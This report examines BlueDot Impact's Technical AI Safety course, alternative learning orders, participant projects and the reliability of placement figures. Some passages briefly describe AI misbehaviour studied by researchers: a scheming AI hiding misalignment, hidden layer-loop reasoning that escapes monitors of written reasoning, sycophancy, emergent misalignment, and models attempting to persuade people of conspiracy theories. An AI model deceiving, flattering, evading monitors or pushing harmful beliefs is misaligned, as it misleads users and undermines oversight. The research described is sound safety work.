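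But ARENA's results are weak evidence about beginners. The summer round had 571 applications, and 26 people finished it. Twelve of those 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one. The organisers say ARENA is not a true entry-level programme. They also select for people likely to work on safety, because the skills they teach are just as useful for making AI more capable. ARENA can put engineering first because its participants have usually learned the context elsewhere.

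People with full-time jobs can follow the same curriculum more slowly. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, spreads it over 14 Saturdays in cities across the Asia-Pacific region.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours leans the same way, but less firmly. Its *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* describes upskilling as developing machine-learning and research skills, and lists ARENA first among its courses, just above BlueDot's old AI Alignment course. But its 67 resources begin with overviews of the field, and it doesn't tell readers to work through them in order.

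### Replication first

Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025 and required applicants to replicate a research result before they could join. According to his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* on Windows on Theory, this "homework zero" involved reproducing a variant of emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Barak offered each applicant up to $40 for computing costs.

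About 70 of the 274 students who had expressed interest took Harvard's first AI safety course. For the midterm, they reproduced one of five papers and added a twist, such as a different model or dataset. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that a good assignment is hard to do and easy to check, and that rebuilding a paper's main figure is both. It can also be useful to the field. Rinberg thinks many safety papers only report that something worked, which leaves others to find out when it stops working.

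Barak could start this way because the students were already well prepared. The prerequisites in *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) include proofs, probability, information theory, an undergraduate machine-learning course and the ability to train a basic network in Python. Rinberg doubts that the format would have worked as well in an undergraduate course.

Replication also doesn't teach people which results are worth replicating. Rinberg noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics, such as persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. BlueDot's sprint uses much the same exercise but puts it after 57 hours of other material, when participants should be better able to choose. However, this means someone who would dislike research may not find out for months.

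### Broader reading first

Some critics think newcomers need more ideas before they learn techniques. Tiled with Pentagons' blog post *77. If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training* (2026) argues that too many safety researchers are naive about power and the history of technology. Its suggested reading includes C. S. Lewis on people who gain control over what later generations will value, Thomas Schelling on how rivals coordinate, and Elinor Ostrom on how communities manage shared resources.

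Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* makes the best case for this list. Perrow studied systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly, and argued that they can fail in ways that better engineering will not prevent. His argument is directly relevant to defence in depth, because a newcomer who has read it is more likely to ask whether another monitor might create a new way for the system to fail.

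The drawback is that reading one book from each category would probably take longer than the whole technical course, and the list is explicitly an addition to the usual introductory texts. Tiled with Pentagons also suggests practical work. One option is to spend about 20 hours using a frontier model for real work while keeping a log of its surprising mistakes. A newcomer could easily do this during AGI Strategy, which would provide concrete examples for the discussions.

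MIT AI Alignment offers a much shorter conceptual route. Its eight-week reading group meets for two hours a week with no work in between, so it takes about 16 hours. It covers outer alignment, inner alignment and threat models before control, oversight, interpretability and evaluations. The early sessions give context by explaining how training can go wrong, whereas BlueDot's AGI Strategy is mostly about the world around AI. Someone who understands inner alignment can see why a model that passes an evaluation may still have the wrong goal. But the theory may stay abstract for people who have never worked with a model, and the conceptual unit was the lowest rated in BlueDot's old course.

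### Fewer courses, more making

Another common piece of advice is to stop taking courses. People who have finished one or two often ask which to take next, and some advisers tell them to pick a narrow problem, set a deadline a few weeks away and publish something. They learn what they are missing by doing the work, and they can show it to an employer later. BlueDot partly agrees. In its guide for engineers, it tells them they will learn more from trying than from months of deliberation.

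This is good advice for someone who has already taken AGI Strategy and is hesitating between three more programmes, but less helpful for someone who can't yet tell a useful problem from a pointless one. It also depends on having free time and readers who will take unknown authors seriously. A sprint can help by providing a deadline, a mentor and an audience.

### Do AI agents change the order?

AI agents can now do much of the programming that beginners once had to do themselves to run a first experiment. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells participants to leave all the programming to AI. Vibe coding means describing what a program should do and letting AI write it, often without reading the result. BlueDot argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should concentrate on research taste: choosing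 experiments, forming hypotheses and changing their minds when the results are surprising. Faster coding leaves time for more experiments and better writing.

BlueDot suggests that participants check the code by asking the same model for a summary and continuing to question it until they are confident. This is the weak point, because a model that got the experiment wrong may well describe it wrongly too. The scientists who spoke to Nature about vibe coding said it had sped up their work considerably, but urged caution.

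It is safer to run a test with a known answer. Suppose an agent writes a probe that appears to detect deception with 95% accuracy on an equal mix of honest and deceptive statements. The participant can shuffle all the labels at random and retrain the probe. Because the labels no longer contain a pattern to learn, accuracy on new statements should fall to about 50%. If it stays high, some of the test examples have probably leaked into the training data. An agent can run this check in minutes, but the participant needs some understanding of how experiments fail to think of it. This may be why the sprint still asks for coding experience even though BlueDot wants AI to write the code.

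Other course designers are also adjusting to AI tools. Barak encouraged students to use generative AI and expected more ambitious projects in return. Rinberg thought the twist in each replication was important partly because a coding agent could otherwise just run the original code.

Neither BlueDot nor Rinberg measured how much beginners learn when agents write their code, so any lesson for newcomers is an inference. If agents can build an experiment once someone has specified it, deciding what to test is a better skill to build a career on than writing the code. But newcomers lack an expert's judgement about what to test, and they are unlikely to get it from reading about research. According to BlueDot's guide for engineers, developing good research taste takes months, so a sprint can only begin the process. Agents therefore strengthen the case for doing a small experiment early, because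 newcomers no longer have to code fluently first. They also make the theory behind the methods more valuable, because people need it to notice when an agent's result is convincing but wrong.

### The first 30 hours for two learners

The example below uses two newcomers, a software engineer who has never trained a model and a machine-learning PhD student who has never worked on safety. The replication hours are illustrative, except for the day of writing up, which follows BlueDot's advice.

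| Learner | BlueDot's recommended order | Replication first |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 2 h introduction; 25 h AGI Strategy; 3 h reading for Unit 1 | 4 h learning to fine-tune and test a small model; 3 h choosing a paper with working code; 11 h reproducing one figure; 4 h changing one thing; 8 h writing up |
| PhD student | 25 h AGI Strategy; 5 h on Unit 1, including the discussion | 2 h choosing a paper; 7 h reproducing one figure; 9 h on an extension; 4 h reading related work; 8 h writing up |

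Under BlueDot's order, the engineer finishes with a view on which threats matter and has met people working on them, but has not run an experiment. If they started with replication instead, the same engineer would finish with public work and a realistic idea of what research is like, though perhaps little idea of why the result matters.

The PhD student already knows how to run experiments, so they would learn less from a replication. They lack an overview of the problems, and BlueDot's order delays most of that until after the first 30 hours. Because AGI Strategy is optional, the student could start with Technical AI Safety and finish all six units in the same 30 hours, while also reading about the main threats. The engineer would gain more from starting with a replication, especially if someone who knows the field helps choose the paper.

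## What participants and researchers say, and what the outcome figures show

Few people have written publicly about taking the Technical AI Safety course, and their reviews are favourable. These are weak evidence, because people who drop out rarely post reviews, and people hoping to work in AI safety have little reason to criticise an organisation that introduces participants to employers.

### Participants and facilitators

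The fullest review is *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, by Tennant, a software engineer who had done some reading beforehand. The course covered parts of the field that were new to Tennant, including alignment research directions, threat models and approaches to evaluation. The interpretability unit had the biggest effect on Tennant, who liked the idea of reading a neural network's source code and is now working on a project called Circuit Generalization. By spring 2026 the core readings no longer explained how to find circuits, so if Tennant took that version, the unit gave participants little preparation for the project it inspired.

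Tennant most appreciated the discussions, which connected the reading to practice and brought out disagreements in the field. The regular sessions also kept Tennant going through a busy few weeks. Both benefits come from studying in a cohort, which the old course also offered, so they are not evidence for the new syllabus.

Another participant, who took BlueDot Impact's course in 2025, took away the lesson that a scheming AI tries to hide its misalignment, which makes detection fundamentally hard. This participant is most interested in evaluation methods and in treating deception as a detection problem, but doesn't say whether that interest came from the course or predated it.

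Neither participant names a fault. Chris Strahle, who facilitated biosecurity groups, is more candid in an August 2026 guide for BlueDot Impact's blog. Some participants told Strahle in the third session that they did not know how to get into the course website. Strahle used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but they still disrupted the session and often turned up unprepared again, so Strahle now asks them to reschedule. The technical course also depends on people reading before they meet, so its facilitators probably face the same problem.

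Jones reported attendance for the old course, but BlueDot does not appear to have published equivalent figures for the new one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shorter course keeps more people to the end. Improving retention was one of the main reasons for shortening it.

### What newcomers produced

The projects from the January 2026 Project Sprint are better evidence of what people can do after the course. They still call for some caution, because BlueDot published the ones it considered outstanding and the sprint also accepts people who learned the material elsewhere.

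*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) examines ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. ELEPHANT uses real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An automated process rewrites each post from the other person's side, and a model that agrees with both narrators counts as sycophantic. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. A missing detail can change who is in the right, so a model could agree with both narrators without flattering either. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, and found a rate of 0.49, compared with 0.66 for DeepSeek's V3.

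Mutalib Begmuratov, whose project also appears on BlueDot Impact's blog, started with a paper about attacking models with poems but found too little detail in it to replicate the work. After talking to a mentor, Begmuratov switched to a study by the research organisation FAR.AI that tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. Begmuratov gave four open-weight models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models attempted persuasion in 85% to 100% of cases, which matched FAR.AI's findings. In small models, safety training also seemed to work less well in Uzbek. Without a mentor, a beginner might have spent much of a 25-hour project on the first paper.

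Tristan von Busch studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that can reason by running some of its layers repeatedly instead of writing out its steps. Anyone monitoring such a model's written reasoning would miss this process. Von Busch used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words it would produce if it stopped there. On arithmetic and logic problems, the decoded answers sometimes changed from wrong to right with more repetitions. Von Busch calls the findings preliminary, and they come from one small model.

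All three started from other people's work, which helps explain how they got results in five weeks. Faw Ali instead used the sprint to build a test of how an AI behaves as a ride-share driver, and then a tool that generates new tests. Ali is now setting up a company, Ocarina Labs, to test AI agents before release.

### Researchers' reactions

BlueDot's most prominent endorsement is from Neel Nanda, who calls a BlueDot course "one of the best low commitment ways to learn about AGI Safety". It is unclear which course he meant, because BlueDot prints the same undated quotation on the pages for both the technical course and the Project Sprint. The description hardly fits the sprint, where participants should already know the basics. Nanda may well have been praising the old technical course, since it was first called AGI Safety Fundamentals. The quotation is therefore not evidence that he approves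 of the new syllabus.

Researchers have said very little about the new syllabus on LessWrong or the EA Forum, where they often discuss this kind of thing. Most discussion there is about the old course or BlueDot in general. For example, *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, an EA Forum post from before the redesign, argues that local groups are still worth starting. A researcher replied that they only occasionally recommend BlueDot courses to newcomers. One objection on LessWrong is that BlueDot steers people towards empirical work at AI companies and has dropped agent foundations. The same objection could be made to the new course, which has no unit on agent foundations.

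A broader criticism is that the field may not need many more junior researchers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators, grantmakers and people who build up the field. Żurek estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, so a student who takes the course to win a fellowship may face a lot of competition. The criticism applies less to experienced engineers and managers, whom BlueDot also recruits.

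### What the placement figures count

BlueDot Impact's figures on its graduates' careers are hard to reconcile. They come from its 2025 portfolio post, two versions of its homepage (the earlier one preserved by Longterm Wiki), and the technical course's page.

| Where and when | People trained | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio post, 2025 | About 5,000 | About 1,000 work in high-impact jobs |
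| Homepage, March 2026 | More than 6,000 | 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months |
| Homepage, November 2026 | More than 10,000 | 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months |
| Course page, November 2026 | More than 10,000 | "100s" are working on making AI go well |

The 2025 figure covers everyone who had a high-impact job at the time, including graduates of the biosecurity and policy courses and possibly people who had such a job before they enrolled. The 25% figure should cover only people who found a new role after finishing a course, but BlueDot doesn't say how many graduates it asked, how many replied or what makes a role impactful. The "100s" may count only work on AI, which could explain why the number is smaller even though the total has doubled.

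Taken literally, 25% of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact quoted Dewi Erwan as saying that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. BlueDot's graduates would make up nearly the whole field, unless many of them found roles in biosecurity or in jobs that Erwan would not count. The 25% figure stayed the same from March to November, while the number of alumni rose by about two-thirds. BlueDot probably calculated it for one group of graduates and left it on the page. Another BlueDot summary of its work was out of date in July 2026, when it still gave a total of just over 5,000 people trained.

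The course page lists frontier labs first among graduates' destinations, but not everyone would count those placements as successes. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave these labs.

None of these figures covers the new technical course alone. The portfolio post came out before the course existed, and the later figures pool all of BlueDot's courses. BlueDot also looks for promising participants during the course, introduces them to hiring managers, and offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to change careers. If BlueDot does get many people into jobs, the introductions and grants may matter more than the reading list.

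BlueDot Impact's earlier study, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, took a better approach by comparing how many participants in one round worked on AI safety at the start with how many did later. This avoids crediting the course for people who already worked in the field. But the study had no comparison group, so some of those who moved into the field later might have done so without the course. That round offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, or 76%. BlueDot is now much more selective, so a higher placement rate today would not show that its teaching had improved.

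### How selection alone could produce 25%

BlueDot Impact rejects about 75% of applicants to its governance course, making it even more selective than AGI Strategy. BlueDot prefers applicants who are already acting on the problem, so they are more likely than most to find a job in the field without any course.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 150 of them will land an impactful role within six months whatever BlueDot does. BlueDot admits 400 people, including 100 of those 150. If the course has no effect at all, the placement rates are

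- admitted: 100 ÷ 400 = 25%
- rejected: 50 ÷ 600 ≈ 8%

BlueDot could truthfully advertise the 25%. Comparing the two groups would make matters worse, because a useless course would appear to triple people's chances.

BlueDot could learn more about whether the course raises placements by choosing at random among applicants close to its admission threshold. It would need about 700 people in each group, admitted and rejected, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in placements from 10% to 15%. That is feasible for an organisation that added roughly 4,000 alumni between March and November 2026, but the trial would probably have to span several courses, and BlueDot would have to turn away some people it wanted to admit.

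Six months would also be too short. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* points out that a placement rate cannot separate getting someone into the right job sooner from bringing in someone who would never have found the field. A longer trial could show the difference: if the people who missed out on the course caught up after two years, the course would mainly have saved time.

### Use by other groups

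Anyone can run their own version of a BlueDot course without asking permission. Organisers may adapt the reading lists, exercises and discussion documents as long as they credit BlueDot and make clear that they are running the course themselves (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Their participants don't get BlueDot's certificate, Slack community or career support.

Groups that want those benefits can ask to host an official cohort. BlueDot pays the facilitator, who must have worked for it before or know the field well. Every participant has to pass BlueDot's normal application process, so the cohort cannot go ahead if too few local applicants do. BlueDot has also paid $4,200 in stipends for facilitators to run the Project Sprint at BAISH, an AI safety group in Buenos Aires.

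BlueDot has been reluctant to do much more for local groups. Jones wrote on the EA Forum that it had tried helping a few of them run courses, but found that involving a third organisation could create more work than it saved. Groups also wanted to teach different things. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, a student organiser praises the readings from BlueDot's older curriculum and describes adapting its discussion materials into slides. The organiser also recommends showing a video in which Andrej Karpathy builds a small language model from scratch, which some students found the most valuable session.

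AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run courses together, uses BlueDot's curriculum for governance, but for technical safety it uses the AI Safety Atlas, an open-source textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign-ups open* (2025) advertised eight weeks of study and an optional four-week project, and reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds had completed the course, with an average satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10. However, AI Safety Collab (2025) had given the same figures when it opened sign-ups for its spring round, so they predate both 2025 rounds and are weak evidence of how well the Atlas worked in them. The spring round already used the Atlas, so the organisers chose it months before BlueDot launched the new technical course and were not rejecting the redesign.
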